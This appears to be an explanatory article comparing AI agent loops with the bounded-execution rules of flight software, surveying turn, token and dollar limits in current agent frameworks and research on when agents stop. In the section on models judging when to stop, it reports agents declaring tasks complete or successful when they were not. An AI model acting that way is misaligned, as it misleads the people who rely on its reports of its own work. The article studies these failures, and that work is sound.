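# Should AI agent loops follow the bounded-execution rules of safety-critical software?

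## Agent loops and the flight-software rules on bounded execution

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeating a cycle called the agent loop. The model selects an action, such as reading a file or running a command. Ordinary software performs the action and returns the result, and the model selects the next one. A simple question may take one or two passes and a large job may take dozens, and nobody can tell the number in advance.

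Programmers who write flight software for aircraft and spacecraft work under rules of bounded execution. Before launch, they must be able to show how many times each loop can repeat, how much memory the program can use and how long its jobs can take. Whether agent loops should follow the same rules depends first on what the rules require, which is less strict than the slogan "no infinite loops" suggests.

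### The agent loop

In outline, the program looks like this:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + task
loop forever:
    reply = model(context)
    add reply to context
    if reply requests no tools:
        return reply
    for each tool call in reply:
        add run(tool call) to context
```

The program exits only at the `return` line, which it reaches only when the model's reply doesn't request a tool. Anthropic's documentation, *How the agent loop works*, describes the same exit condition in the company's toolkit for building agents on its Claude models. The toolkit doesn't limit passes or spending unless the developer sets a limit. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop* documents another toolkit that runs the same cycle of reasoning and tool use.

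So the model's output determines when the run ends. If the model keeps finding things to improve, or keeps retrying a command that always fails, the program keeps running, and none of the eight lines will stop it. A reader also can't tell from the code how many passes the loop will make, because that depends on text the model writes during the run.

A turn is one pass of the agent loop, consisting of one model call and any tool calls it requests. Anthropic gives the example of an agent fixing failing tests. In the first turn, the agent runs the tests and sees three failures. In the second, it reads two files, and in the third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again. The fourth turn is a plain text reply reporting the fix, which ends the loop. A limit of two turns would have stopped the run before the edit.

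A token is the unit in which models read and write text, usually a word or a piece of one. The context is everything the model receives each turn: its instructions, the descriptions of its tools, and all the replies and results so far. It grows with every turn. When the context nears its limit, Anthropic's toolkit replaces the older part with a summary and the loop continues, so filling the context does not end the run.

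The scaffold, which some developers call a harness, is the ordinary software around the model. It runs the agent loop, executes the tools and enforces any limits. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. In Anthropic's toolkit, a subagent begins with a fresh conversation and returns only its final reply.

Flight-software rules also forbid recursion and allocating memory while the program runs, and the loop in the outline can do both. `run(tool call)` can start a subagent, which is a copy of the loop, so the program is recursive if subagents may start further subagents. The context grows with every turn, so the program allocates more memory as it runs.

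### No recursion, bounded loops, fixed memory

*The Power of 10* (Holzmann, 2006) condenses the main rules into a list short enough to remember. Holzmann, who led the Laboratory for Reliable Software at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), complained that most existing coding guidelines had well over 100 rules, few allowed automatic checking, and developers took little notice of them. He proposed ten rules instead, mainly for C, each specific enough for a tool to check. The first three concern bounded execution.

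Rule 1 bans `goto` and similar jumps. It also bans recursion, in which a function calls itself directly or through other functions. Holzmann expected the ban on recursion to surprise people. He justified it by pointing out that without recursion, the map of which function calls which has no cycles, so an analysis tool can follow every chain of calls to its end. The tool can then prove limits on running time and on the size of the stack, the memory that holds the working data of functions in progress.

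Saleab, Sax and colleagues (2024), in *Low-level memory and timing analysis of flight code for unmanned aerial systems*, did this stack calculation for the flight computer of an unmanned electric aircraft. Their compiler reported how much stack each function needs, and a script added up the figures along the most demanding chain of calls, which came to 9,120 bytes with compiler optimization switched off. To check the total, they filled the stack with a known byte pattern, ran the controller, and found that it had overwritten 9,264 bytes. The difference was a small portion that the operating system reserves for itself. If any function had called itself, the chain would have had no fixed depth, and the script could not have calculated a total.

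Rule 2 requires loops to have a fixed bound, a maximum number of iterations that they cannot exceed. Holzmann wants it to be "trivially possible" for a checking tool to prove the bound by static analysis, that is, from the code alone without running it. If the tool cannot do so, the code breaks the rule, even if the loop always ends in practice and a person could prove that it does. JPL's later coding standard applies the same principle to mission-critical code, which "should not just be arguably, but trivially correct".

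This strictness makes Rule 2 enforceable despite the halting problem, which is that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. The rule rejects every loop whose bound the tool cannot find, including many harmless ones, and the programmer has to rewrite them.

Rule 3 forbids dynamic memory allocation after initialization, so a running program can use only the memory it obtained at startup. Holzmann gives two reasons. The routines that allocate and free memory often behave unpredictably, which can badly affect performance. Programmers also make many kinds of mistakes with them, such as forgetting to release memory, using it after releasing it, or asking for more than the machine has. Combined with Rule 1, which bans recursion, Rule 3 makes it possible to prove that a program will never run out of memory. Without dynamic allocation, the stack is the only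 memory that can still grow, and without recursion, a tool can calculate an upper limit on the stack's size.

JPL's institutional standard for C (JPL 2009) makes all three rules binding. Rule 3 requires every loop to have a bound that a checking tool can confirm, Rule 4 bans recursion, and Rule 5 bans dynamic allocation after a task (one of the jobs that share the flight computer) has initialized. The stated reasons largely repeat Holzmann's. Bounded loops and the absence of recursion prevent "runaway code" and help make performance predictable for all tasks. An ordinary counting loop complies easily, because its body only has to not change the counter.

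### What happens when a loop hits its bound

Other loops take more work. Both documents use the example of a linked list, a chain of records in which each record stores the address of the next. A program walks the chain until it finds a record with no successor. The code gives no hint of how long the chain is, and if a memory fault makes the last record point back to an earlier one, the walk never ends. The remedy is a counter:

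```
count = 0
while node exists:
    if not assert(count < 64):
        return ERROR
    count = count + 1
    process(node)
    node = node.next
return OK
```

With a valid list of ten records, the loop runs ten times and returns `OK`. With a circular list, it processes 64 records, fails the check on the 65th pass and returns `ERROR`. A tool can now confirm the bound without any information about the list.

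The check is an assertion, a test of something that should always be true, and Holzmann's other rules cover what happens when it fails. Rule 5 requires a failed assertion to lead to an explicit recovery action, such as returning an error to the calling function. Rule 7 requires the calling function to check the returned value. *The Power of Ten*, Holzmann's own version of the article, adds the code for such an assertion. On a desktop machine, it prints a message with the file and line. A processor inside a spacecraft has nowhere to print, so there the assertion becomes a true-or-false test that only triggers the recovery.

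Holzmann reserves assertions for conditions that should never arise in real operation, so the programmer picks a bound, such as 64, that is longer than any list the program should meet. Reaching the bound means something has broken. An agent's turn limit is often different, because a run that is working properly can reach it on a hard task. In its own sample program, Anthropic treats that outcome as routine and suggests resuming the session with a higher limit.

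The Safety-Critical Rust Consortium's draft guideline for the Rust programming language, *Ensure all loops have a termination condition that is provably reachable*, covers a case closer to the agent loop. One of its examples of bad code is a loop that waits for a device to report that it is ready. The device may never do so, just as the model may never give the reply that would end an agent loop. The draft suggests two fixes, which are to limit the loop to 100 attempts or to 100 milliseconds and return an error when the limit is reached.

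The consortium is more lenient than Holzmann in one respect. It accepts a termination argument in place of a preset limit. This is a proof that a process must end, usually by showing that some quantity falls at each step and cannot fall forever. Its example is binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly discarding half of what remains, so it must eventually run out of entries to search, however long the list is. The draft concedes that no tool can settle every such case and that engineers will have to use judgment and record their reasons. To make a termination argument of this kind for an agent loop, somebody would first have to find a quantity that falls with every turn.

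### Loops meant never to end

Some flight software, such as the process scheduler that shares the processor among tasks, must keep running for as long as the computer is on. Holzmann exempts such loops from Rule 2 and applies the reverse rule to them, that a checking tool should be able to prove the loop *cannot* terminate. Like Rule 2, this guards against a fault, because if a scheduler ever returned, nothing would be left to run the other tasks.

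The rule and its reverse allow only loops that provably end or provably never end. They exclude an agent loop without a limit, because its designers intend it to finish but no tool can show that it will.

JPL drew the exception differently. Its Rule 3 permits a single non-terminating loop per task or thread, at the place where the task receives and processes requests. The standard's name for this is a server loop, and the programmer must mark it with a fixed comment so that people and tools can find it:

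```
loop forever:                  /* @non-terminating@ */
    request = wait for next request
    handle(request)
```

JPL's Rule 3 restricts where a non-terminating loop may appear and how many there may be, and it requires a label, but it doesn't require proof that the loop never ends. The exemption covers only the outer loop. Inside `handle`, every loop still needs a bound and recursion is still banned, so the work on each request must finish even though the service runs indefinitely. On a literal reading, an agent loop working on a single task belongs inside `handle` and needs a bound, while the program that waits for tasks is the server loop.

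The Safety-Critical Rust Consortium's draft allows a main control loop if the programmer documents what will end it from outside, such as a shutdown signal from a supervising task. The sample loop reads sensors, computes an output and drives the actuators. According to its comments, analysis has verified that each pass finishes within 10 milliseconds. The draft is inconsistent, though. The text of the rule permits such a loop, but under a note on the sample, the checking tool still reports it as a violation so that the developer must go through a formal process to keep it.

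### Scope, levels and waivers

JPL's standard primarily targets mission-critical flight software in C, which means embedded programs that generally work under stricter resource constraints than, for example, ground software. Most agents run on servers on Earth, which the standard was not written for. This weakens the case for adopting all of its rules, though it affects some rules more than others. The argument for fixed memory rests largely on small machines and tight deadlines, while the argument against runaway code holds on any computer where somebody pays for the running time.

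JPL's coding standard has six levels of compliance, and a project can certify different parts of its flight software at different levels, so not all flight code must follow every rule. Projects choose the levels by weighing schedule and cost against mission risk. The first level has two rules about staying within the C language. The second, "Predictable Execution", adds ten, including the rules on loops, recursion and memory. The third and fourth levels bring the total to 31, and the last two add rules from MISRA C, a guideline that began in the car industry, for a total of 120.

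The drafters expected that new code could meet the first four levels with no measurable effect on schedule or cost, but that code written before the standard would take more effort at each level. They favored the rules and gave no figures to support this forecast. Holzmann likewise reported "encouraging results" from experimental use at JPL but gave no failure rates. Both documents argue mainly that the rules make code checkable, without measuring how many failures the rules prevent.

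Exceptions are possible but hard to get. A project may depart from the standard's "should" rules if it justifies each case, but the "shall" rules are binding, and all the rules on loops, recursion and memory are "shall" rules. To break one, a project must file a written waiver request with substantial evidence, which a team of software experts from elsewhere in JPL evaluates. Neither the engineer in charge nor the head of the mission can approve the waiver.

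### Time limits and DO-178C

Flight software limits loop iterations partly to bound execution time. The worst-case execution time is the longest a piece of code can take on a given computer. If a loop runs at most *N* times and each pass takes at most *c*, the loop takes at most *N* × *c*, plus a little overhead. For example, if each of the 64 records in the list above takes at most 5 microseconds, the loop takes at most 320 microseconds plus overhead. When one such loop runs inside another, their iteration limits multiply. If either *N* or *c* has no upper limit, the loop has no worst-case execution time.

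The formula also applies to agents, and it shows why a turn limit alone does not bound a run's duration. A run limited to thirty turns can last indefinitely if a tool call can hang. If each turn is also limited to ten minutes, the run must end within five hours, which is a valid bound but a very loose one by the standards of flight control.

The aircraft that Saleab and colleagues studied shows how tight those standards are. Its controller reads the sensors and sets the speeds of ten motors every 20 milliseconds, and it must finish early enough to leave time for other tasks. The controller stayed well inside the limit in every test, but the researchers would not rely on this because they could not be sure the margin would hold in all flight scenarios. Their data support this caution, since with the processor's caches (small, fast memory close to the processor) switched off, the controller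 took about 1.6 times as long in simulated flight as it did idling on the bench.

Engineers can find a program's worst-case running time in three ways. They can analyze the code against a detailed model of the processor, which requires no hardware but a lot of modeling. They can run the program on the real machine and record the longest time they see, though the worst case may be longer. Or they can combine the two methods. Saleab and colleagues did this with a commercial tool that assumes every block of code takes its longest observed time and every loop runs its largest observed number of passes. The estimate therefore depends on the quality of the test runs, which the team collected on the idle bench. If a loop made 12 passes in testing but 40 in flight, the estimate would be unreliable. A proven loop bound removes the dependence on the number of passes observed in testing.

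Civil aviation uses DO-178C, a 2011 standard for airborne software that US and European regulators recognize. The standard is not itself law. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA on using the standard, describes it as an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one. A manufacturer may use another if it gives an equivalent level of safety and the regulator approves it.

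The sources closest to DO-178C describe a demand for evidence about timing, not the ban on unbounded loops that people sometimes cite it for. According to Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, the standard does not require particular coding rules. Developers choose a set, often MISRA C, and then have to show that they followed it. The obligations on timing are more specific. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide that the US aviation regulator wrote for its own engineers, developers reviewing source code must assess how the compiler, the linker (which joins the compiled pieces into one program) and the hardware affect worst-case execution timing, and the FAA's engineers must check that they did. Rapita Systems, which sells timing tools, notes that the summary a developer submits at the end now has to cover "timing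 margins including worst-case execution time".

DO-178C also added a glossary entry for "unbounded recursive algorithm", which the FAA says clarifies a term the previous edition left undefined. The entry does not prohibit such algorithms. The Safety-Critical Rust Consortium interprets the standard more strictly, listing it among several that require proof that software "terminates correctly or handles non-termination safely". That is a second-hand summary, and even on that reading a loop may run forever if the design handles it safely. In practice, requiring timing evidence has much of the effect of a ban on unbounded loops, because a developer cannot give a worst-case time for a function that contains one. Any loop in code with a deadline therefore needs a bound. The main control loop is an exception because engineers time each cycle rather than the whole flight.

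Regulators also look for more than proof before launch. The FAA's advisory document *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) lists foreseeable sources of software error, including dynamic allocation, resource contention and timing faults caused by a lack of partitioning. For software at levels A and B, where failures have the most serious consequences, it recommends protection while the program is running, since static analysis alone "may not be adequate".

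Partitioning is one such protection. Under ARINC 653, an avionics standard for programs that share a computer, each program has its own region of memory and fixed time windows in a repeating schedule. Suppose flight control gets the first 40 milliseconds of every 100 and a maintenance log gets the next 20. If the log gets stuck in a loop, the operating system takes the processor away when its 20 milliseconds are up, and flight control starts on time in the next cycle. The log remains stuck, but it can waste only its own share of time, and enforcing that limit requires no proof about its loops. JPL cites ARINC 653 as a good example of how to structure safety-critical software. Saleab and colleagues note that small unmanned aircraft rarely have this kind of separation.

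A watchdog timer is an independent timer that resets or stops a system unless the system signals in time that it is working. The Safety-Critical Rust Consortium regards it as a last resort, because a design that relies on the reset to end a loop is already faulty, and the reset may lose critical data.

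## How current agent frameworks limit their loops

Agent frameworks commonly come with loop limits that are off by default. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK is one example. Anthropic considers running without limits acceptable for a well-defined task, but it warns that a prompt such as "improve this codebase" can run long and recommends a budget for agents in production.

Docker's program for running agents lets developers limit money, tokens and working time, but each is unlimited until the developer enters a number (*Budget*). LiteLLM's gateway, a server that forwards agents' model calls to the companies that run the models, has optional caps on calls and dollars (*Agent Iteration Budgets*).

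OpenAI sets a default limit in one of its agent products but not in the other. Its Agents SDK raises an error when a run exceeds the number of turns set by the `max_turns` parameter, according to OpenAI's documentation. The default was ten in version 0.6.0, from November 2025, according to Tessl, which republishes software documentation.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has two token budgets and applies neither by default. The goal budget covers a goal, an objective that Codex can pursue for hours without further input. *Codex /goal Implementation*, erbanku's description of the feature's internals, lists this budget as optional. The rollout budget covers all the agents working in a session. OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample configuration file for Codex, marks it as under development and off by default.

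| System and setting | What it limits | Default | Who enforces it | Do subagents share it? | What the run returns at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Claude Agent SDK, `max_turns` | Turns | No limit | The toolkit | Not specified | Error result with the cost and a session ID, but no final text |
| Anthropic Claude Agent SDK, `max_budget_usd` | Dollars | No limit | The toolkit, after each model response | Yes | Error result with the cost and a session ID, but no final text |
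| OpenAI Agents SDK, `max_turns` | Turns | 10 (version 0.6.0) | The toolkit | Each run takes its own number | An exception, `MaxTurnsExceeded` |
| Codex, goal budget | Tokens | No limit | Codex | One goal per conversation thread | Goal status `budget_limited` |
| OpenAI Codex, rollout budget | Weighted tokens | Off | Codex, after each model response | Yes | The same event as any aborted job |
| Docker, agent budget | Dollars, tokens, working time | No limit | Docker's agent runner, between turns | Yes | A message naming the limit, and a `budget_exceeded` event |
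| LiteLLM, session caps | Model calls, dollars | No limit | The gateway, before each call | Only calls with the same session ID count together | Error 429 in reply to the next model call |

### Turn caps

Of these settings, a turn cap is the most like a loop bound in flight software, because the toolkit only has to count turns. Anthropic counts the final text reply as well as every turn that uses tools, so the test-fixing run in its documentation, which has three tool-use turns and one reply, needs a cap of four. With a cap of three, the agent would fix the code and see the tests pass, but the run would end in an error with no final reply.

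Framework makers also use "turn" for different amounts of work. OpenAI's *Running agents* calls a whole run "one application-level turn", but `max_turns` in the same toolkit counts passes of the loop within that run. Developers who copy a limit from one product to another should check what it counts.

Anthropic's count can also restart. A program can send new messages to a running session, and if one is still waiting when the cap stops the current work, the toolkit processes it with a new count. But the dollar total keeps accumulating across messages. As in JPL's server loop, the work for each request is bounded.

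When a run exceeds its cap, OpenAI's toolkit raises an exception that can include details of the run so far, according to Tessl's copy of the documentation. Anthropic's toolkit returns an error result from which the developer can resume the session, and in its simplest mode it then also raises an error. An exception has much the same effect as Holzmann's rule on checking returned values, because a program that doesn't handle the exception stops.

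### Turns and cost

Many developers set a turn cap to control the bill, but the cap limits it only loosely because the model receives the whole context again on every turn. If a run starts with 10,000 tokens of context and adds 500 per turn, the model processes about 1.1 million tokens over 50 turns and about 3.5 million over 100, roughly three times as many. The bill grows more slowly than the token count because providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and cached.

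Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, estimated how cost grows in practice from 600 published runs by coding agents. The runs came from two scaffolds, OpenHands and SWE-agent, each paired with two models whose weights are public. The published data contained the conversations but no bills. Kumar therefore rebuilt the context turn by turn, worked out which tokens the cache would have supplied, and priced the rest in full. Across all the runs, cost rose with the number of turns roughly as

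```
cost = constant × turns^1.23
```

On this curve, doubling the number of turns multiplies the cost by about 2.3, and increasing it tenfold multiplies the cost by about 17. The tenth of runs with the fewest turns had a median of 36 turns, and the tenth with the most had a median of 168. The median cost of the longer runs was about seven times as high. Turn count alone explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, while the average size of the tool results explained 4%.

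Part of this relationship is arithmetic, as Kumar acknowledges, because a run's cost is a sum over its turns. The more informative finding is that the exponent is above 1, so later turns tend to cost more than earlier ones. The exponent may differ in other settings. The calculation assumes near-ideal caching, with 98.6% of input tokens discounted. A worse cache would make re-reading more expensive, so cost would probably climb more steeply. Commercial models may also behave differently from the two in the sample. A bigger problem for anyone choosing a cap is that the dataset's creators removed every run that reached its iteration limit, so the curve contains no runaway loops, which are the runs a cap is meant to catch.

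A turn cap does imply a ceiling on cost, by the same *N* × *c* reasoning that gives flight software its worst-case execution time. Suppose the model can read at most 200,000 tokens at once and input costs $3 per million tokens, the undiscounted list price in one of Kumar's examples. Each turn then costs at most $0.60 in input, and 100 turns cost at most $60, plus the cost of the model's output. With a perfect cache and cached text at a tenth of the price, the 100-turn run described above would cost about $1.20 in input. The ceiling is valid but 50 times the expected figure, and it no longer holds if a tool call can start a subagent or spend money in some other way.

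### Budgets in dollars, tokens and time

A dollar budget limits spending directly, but the scaffold can calculate a response's cost only after it arrives. In Anthropic's toolkit, the response that reaches the cap still finishes and counts toward the total. Docker checks spending between turns, so a run can overshoot by the turn in progress. The overshoot is usually small. For example, Docker's sample message shows $0.0312 spent against a limit of $0.0300. Both companies advise leaving some headroom. ARINC 653 partitions are stricter because they cut a program off mid-step.

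Docker's dollar limit counts only models for which it has prices, so a model on the developer's own server adds nothing to the total unless the developer enters a price. If the price is missing, Docker displays a warning, but the dollar limit won't stop the run, though a token limit would.

Docker's time limit applies to the total time agents spend working, excluding idle time while the user reads or types. It does not interrupt a model call or tool that has already started. If a tool hangs, the run never reaches the next check, so this setting cannot replace a watchdog timer.

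Codex has the opposite gap. It limits much of the formula's *c*, the length of a step, but not *N*, the number of steps. OpenAI's sample configuration gives default limits for many single operations, including 60 seconds for a call to an external tool server, five minutes of silence from the model provider, and four retries for a failed request.

LiteLLM's gateway enforces its caps from outside the agent's program, so a fault in the scaffold can't switch them off. Flight engineers want watchdogs to be independent for the same reason. The gateway counts calls by session, so it still depends on the agent to attach a session ID to each call, but an operator can make it reject calls without one. The counters expire after an hour by default, and LiteLLM doesn't specify whether each new call renews the hour. If calls don't renew it, an agent that works all day gets a new allowance every hour.

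At the limit, the gateway returns HTTP error 429 ("too many requests"). Client software often treats this error as temporary and retries. The gateway would refuse the retries too, so spending stops, but the agent's loop may keep running.

Every budget covers a period and resets when a new one starts. Docker's budget lasts for one session, and Anthropic's continues through a conversation until someone clears it. A scheduled job that opens a new session every hour gets the full budget each time, so its owner also needs to limit the number of sessions or the daily total.

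Framework makers disagree about whether reaching a limit is a failure. Anthropic returns an error. Docker's evaluation tool records budget stops separately, and a run that stops on its budget can still pass the test. Docker asks the user whether to continue when a run reaches its iteration limit, but not when it runs out of budget, because in Docker's view the developer chose that ceiling deliberately and should have to edit the configuration to raise it.

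### Subagents multiply per-agent limits

Limiting each agent's turns does not limit the total for a job that several agents share. Suppose each agent may take 30 turns and can start one subagent per turn. If the subagents start none of their own, the job can take 30 + 30 × 30 = 930 turns. With one more level of subagents, it can take 27,930. Nested loops in flight software multiply too, but there the programmer can read the depth of nesting from the code.

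Costs can multiply in the same way. Docker points out that if each agent had its own allowance, a run could spend `max_cost` × *N* by starting *N* subagents, so the ceiling would not limit total spending for the workloads that most need a limit. Capping the number of simultaneous subagents doesn't limit *N*. OpenAI's sample configuration has such a cap, with six as the example value, but another subagent can start when one finishes, so the cap limits how fast a job spends money but not how much it spends in total.

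Microsoft's Agent Framework, which combined AutoGen with another earlier project, has a related gap. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes two limits in a component that Microsoft added in July 2026. Developers can set it to rerun an agent a bounded number of times, depending on the outcome of a check, and it caps the rounds of tool calls within a single request. The paper argues that a cap of this kind covers only one request. An operator who wants to know the worst case for a whole job before it starts needs a limit on the total.

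The remedy is a single limit shared by all agents. In Docker's system, two agents assigned to the same $0.03 budget can spend no more than $0.03 between them, apart from the overshoot. Anthropic's dollar cap includes subagents. Once spending reaches the cap, attempts to start another subagent fail, and the toolkit stops any subagents still running in the background. This behavior requires version 2.1.217 or later of Claude Code, the program the toolkit runs on. Developers who monitor consumption themselves need to check which field they are reading, since the `usage` field in Anthropic's results covers only the main agent, while a separate field also includes its subagents.

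Codex's rollout budget uses a shared ledger too. According to rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] abort turns when rollout budgets expire (token budget 3/3)*, an OpenAI code change from June, each agent records its token use in the ledger after every model response. When the total reaches the limit, the agent that recorded the last response aborts, and each of the others aborts when it next records its use. Codex doesn't interrupt them sooner, which makes the limit a "soft boundary".

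When many agents run at once, their token use can far exceed a soft boundary. OpenAI's sample values are a limit of 100,000 tokens and six subagents, or seven agents including the main one. If the ledger is just below the limit while all seven are waiting for responses, and each response counts for 15,000 tokens, the final total is nearly 205,000. To find the true maximum, a developer has to add one full response per agent to the limit.

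The count also depends on two weights, one applied to the tokens the model reads and the other to the tokens it writes. OpenAI's file sets both to 1.0 by default, while Vaughan's *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* gives 0.1 for reading. A turn that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000 counts as 11,000 under OpenAI's figures and 2,000 under Vaughan's, so the same limit would allow more than five times as many such turns under Vaughan's. OpenAI's file is the better authority, but a developer who depends on the limit should set both weights in the configuration, because the feature is still under development and its defaults can change.

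A shared total limits a whole tree of subagents without banning recursion. The limit holds no matter how many subagents there are or how deeply they nest.

### Codex goals

OpenAI added goals to Codex on April 30, 2026. Given a goal, Codex keeps looping until it judges the goal complete or uses up the configured token budget (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). The feature left its experimental stage on May 21, and OpenAI announced that Codex would keep working "even across hours or days" (quoted in gihyo.jp, 2026).

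Goal mode changes the exit condition of the agent loop. When the model gives a reply without a tool request, Codex inserts a prompt to continue, which puts a second loop around the first:

```
loop forever:
    run the agent loop until the model gives a plain reply
    if the model has marked the goal complete: stop
    if the goal has a token budget and has used it up: stop
    add a prompt to continue
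```

erbanku's account fills in the controls. Codex stores the goal in a database together with its status, its optional budget and running counts of tokens and time. The model can create a goal, look it up and mark it complete, but it can't pause or resume one. Shi, who also read the code, lists "blocked" and "usage-limited" among the possible statuses, which suggests that an account's usage allowance can halt a goal that has no budget of its own.

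The user defines success. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends one objective and one stopping condition, plus commands or files that prove progress. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, Codex uses the goal text both as the starting prompt and as the criteria for deciding whether the task is complete. gu-log's *OpenAI's Codex Goals Guide* (2026) describes a goal as a contract that covers what should be true at the end, what evidence should prove it and which constraints must hold throughout, but sets no limit on turns, tokens or hours.

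OpenAI tells users that Codex will stop when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition" and that they needn't monitor it in the meantime. *Follow a goal* doesn't mention the token budget, so a user who follows its instructions starts a job that can run for days with no preset resource limit other than the account's. If the stopping condition can't be met, the job ends only if the model stops anyway, the account reaches its limit or the user intervenes.

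### A survey of 70 open-source projects

Most open-source agent projects seem to use the plain agent loop, in which the model chooses each step based on its context and the program has no explicit schedule. In *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, Hu (2026) examined 70 projects as of April 2026 and put 42 of them (60%) in this category. Hu started with 340 code repositories and removed copies, tutorials, projects without tool use and projects with little following. Two reviewers then classified the rest by how each system chooses its next step. The other categories included fixed sets of states, graphs of steps, and programs that respond to outside events.

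The 42 projects do not all lack limits, and Hu did not count how many do. Docker's agent runner, for example, is one of the 42 and has ceilings on money, tokens and time. An explicit graph does not guarantee that a run will end, either. LangGraph, the most widely used graph-based framework in Hu's account, lets the model's output determine the route during a run, and developers can add steps while the graph is running. Hu's claim about the plain loop is only that the model decides whether to retry a failed step, and the loop's structure does not limit the number of attempts.

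The survey gives only an approximate count of loop designs. Hu describes the choice of projects as subjective. The appendix lists 50 agent-loop projects under a heading that gives the total as 41. Removing the eight that also appear under other categories leaves 42. Twelve projects combine several designs, and classifying them differently would change a category's share by up to ten percentage points. The plain loop would still be the most common type, at between half and 70% of the sample.

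### Which defaults would meet the flight rule

Among the defaults in the table, only the ten-turn limit in OpenAI's Agents SDK would satisfy Holzmann's Rule 2, which requires a provable loop bound. The SDK counts turns and reports an error when the count exceeds a fixed number, like the counter in the linked-list example. Anthropic's loop would also qualify if the developer set `max_turns=30`, but it doesn't by default. The remaining systems have no default bound. Docker's iteration limit wouldn't qualify even when a developer sets it, because a user can extend it by answering a question on the screen.

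A token budget can also bound an agent's loop. The number of tokens left can serve as the decreasing quantity in a termination argument, which the Safety-Critical Rust Consortium's draft accepts in place of a preset limit. Every model call uses at least one token, so an agent with 100,000 tokens can't take more than 100,000 turns, and in practice it will take far fewer. The argument holds only if every call counts against the budget, nothing refills it, and each model call and tool call eventually returns. A dollar limit on a model without a price therefore doesn't qualify, and a gateway counter that expires after an hour may not either. Even a loop that meets these conditions would violate Holzmann's rule, because the token counts come from the model provider during the run and a static analysis tool can't determine them from the code.

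These systems are further from meeting Rules 1 and 3. Codex lets subagents start subagents, which is recursion. Vaughan's sample settings limit the depth to three levels, but Holzmann's Rule 1 bans even limited recursion. Rule 3 bans allocating memory after initialization, and in all of these systems the context grows during the run. A scaffold could, however, reserve enough memory at the start for the longest context the model accepts.

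The Agents SDK's default cap of ten turns is the only default that meets Rule 2, but it is too low for much of the work that agents now do. In Kumar's four combinations of model and scaffold, the median run that finished without reaching its limit took between 60 and 134 turns. A cap of ten would have stopped a typical run less than a fifth of the way through. Developers who use the SDK for similar work have to set a higher cap, and Rule 2 requires only that a cap exist.

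## The case for hard limits fixed and proved before the run

Some researchers argue that a cap on an agent's loop should let the operator calculate the worst case before authorizing a run, and that software outside the model should enforce the cap whatever the model does. Flight engineers get both from bounded loops. The case for bounding agents the same way starts with evidence that models judge their own progress badly.

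### Models as judges of when to stop

A plain agent loop lets the model decide when to stop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a run in which the task required a connection speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The model declared the task done when the measured speed was 27.5, and the scaffold ended the run.

The researchers tested such judgments on a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers. Agents had to end each message to the customer with a tag naming the stage of the task, from gathering information to complete. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the right stage at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but no more than 11.5% of the time in between. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, was right at every checkpoint in the middle of a task once the researchers had stripped the formatting around its tags, but it recognized a finished task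 only 48% of the time. Claude Opus 5, also newer, showed a similar pattern. Part of the shortfall may come from tasks that end with a transfer to a human, which the models may not have counted as complete. The tags didn't control the runs, so these figures measure what the models reported and are only indirect evidence of when they would stop.

A hard limit helps when an agent stops too late, but not when it stops too early. *DeployBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can get published research software running, recorded 181 failed runs. In 102 of them the agent chose to stop, and in 60 of those it reported success. A turn cap would not have helped because these runs never reached one. They needed a check on the finished work. Jason Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, built a check that accepts an answer only if software can recompute each required claim from the run's recorded results.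 Under the controller used for comparison, 40 of 66 test runs ended early with an unsupported answer. Under Liu's check none did, and the number of supported answers didn't fall.

The case for hard limits needs evidence that agents fail to stop when they should. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that act in simulated physical environments and found that some often used up their whole budget without ever reporting that they were done. InternVL3.5-38B did this 66.1% of the time. Some of these agents had already reached the goal, and only the budget stopped them.

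Coding agents also keep working when they are making no progress. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 software problems. All eight models failed on 100 of the problems, and they generally used more tokens on those than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest this is probably because models can't reliably recognize a task they can't solve. Accuracy leveled off at intermediate cost, and in the most expensive runs the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may give up sooner.

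### Forecasts and ceilings

Operators need a ceiling because costs are hard to predict. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and that runs on one task could differ by a factor of 30. Models asked to forecast their own token use underestimated it, and the correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39. Human experts' estimates of how long tasks would take predicted token use only moderately well. Of the tasks they rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

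*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that a single trial run costing 11 cents could predict spending on a new task, across different instructions and effort settings, with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without any measurement.

That makes planning easier, but a typical error is a poor guide to the worst run. If a company starts 1,000 runs overnight, a forecast of $2 per run suggests a bill of about $2,000, but a handful of runaway loops could add any amount to it. If each run also has a $5 ceiling, the bill can't exceed $5,000, apart from any overshoot. The forecast helps the company choose a ceiling that ordinary runs won't reach.

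### The flight rules in agent terms

The rules on loops, recursion and memory each have an agent version, and together they let an operator calculate a maximum.

| Flight rule | Agent version | What the operator can then calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Every loop has a fixed bound | A cap on turns | The longest possible run of one agent, in turns |
| No recursion | No subagents below the first level, or one shrinking allowance for all agents | The total number of turns in a job |
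| No memory allocation after initialization | A maximum context length | The most that one turn can cost in input |
| A watchdog timer | A time limit that a separate process enforces | How long a stalled call can hold up the run |

A literal ban on recursion would let the main agent start subagents but stop the subagents from starting more. In the earlier example with 30 turns per agent and one subagent per turn, this limits the job to 930 turns instead of 27,930.

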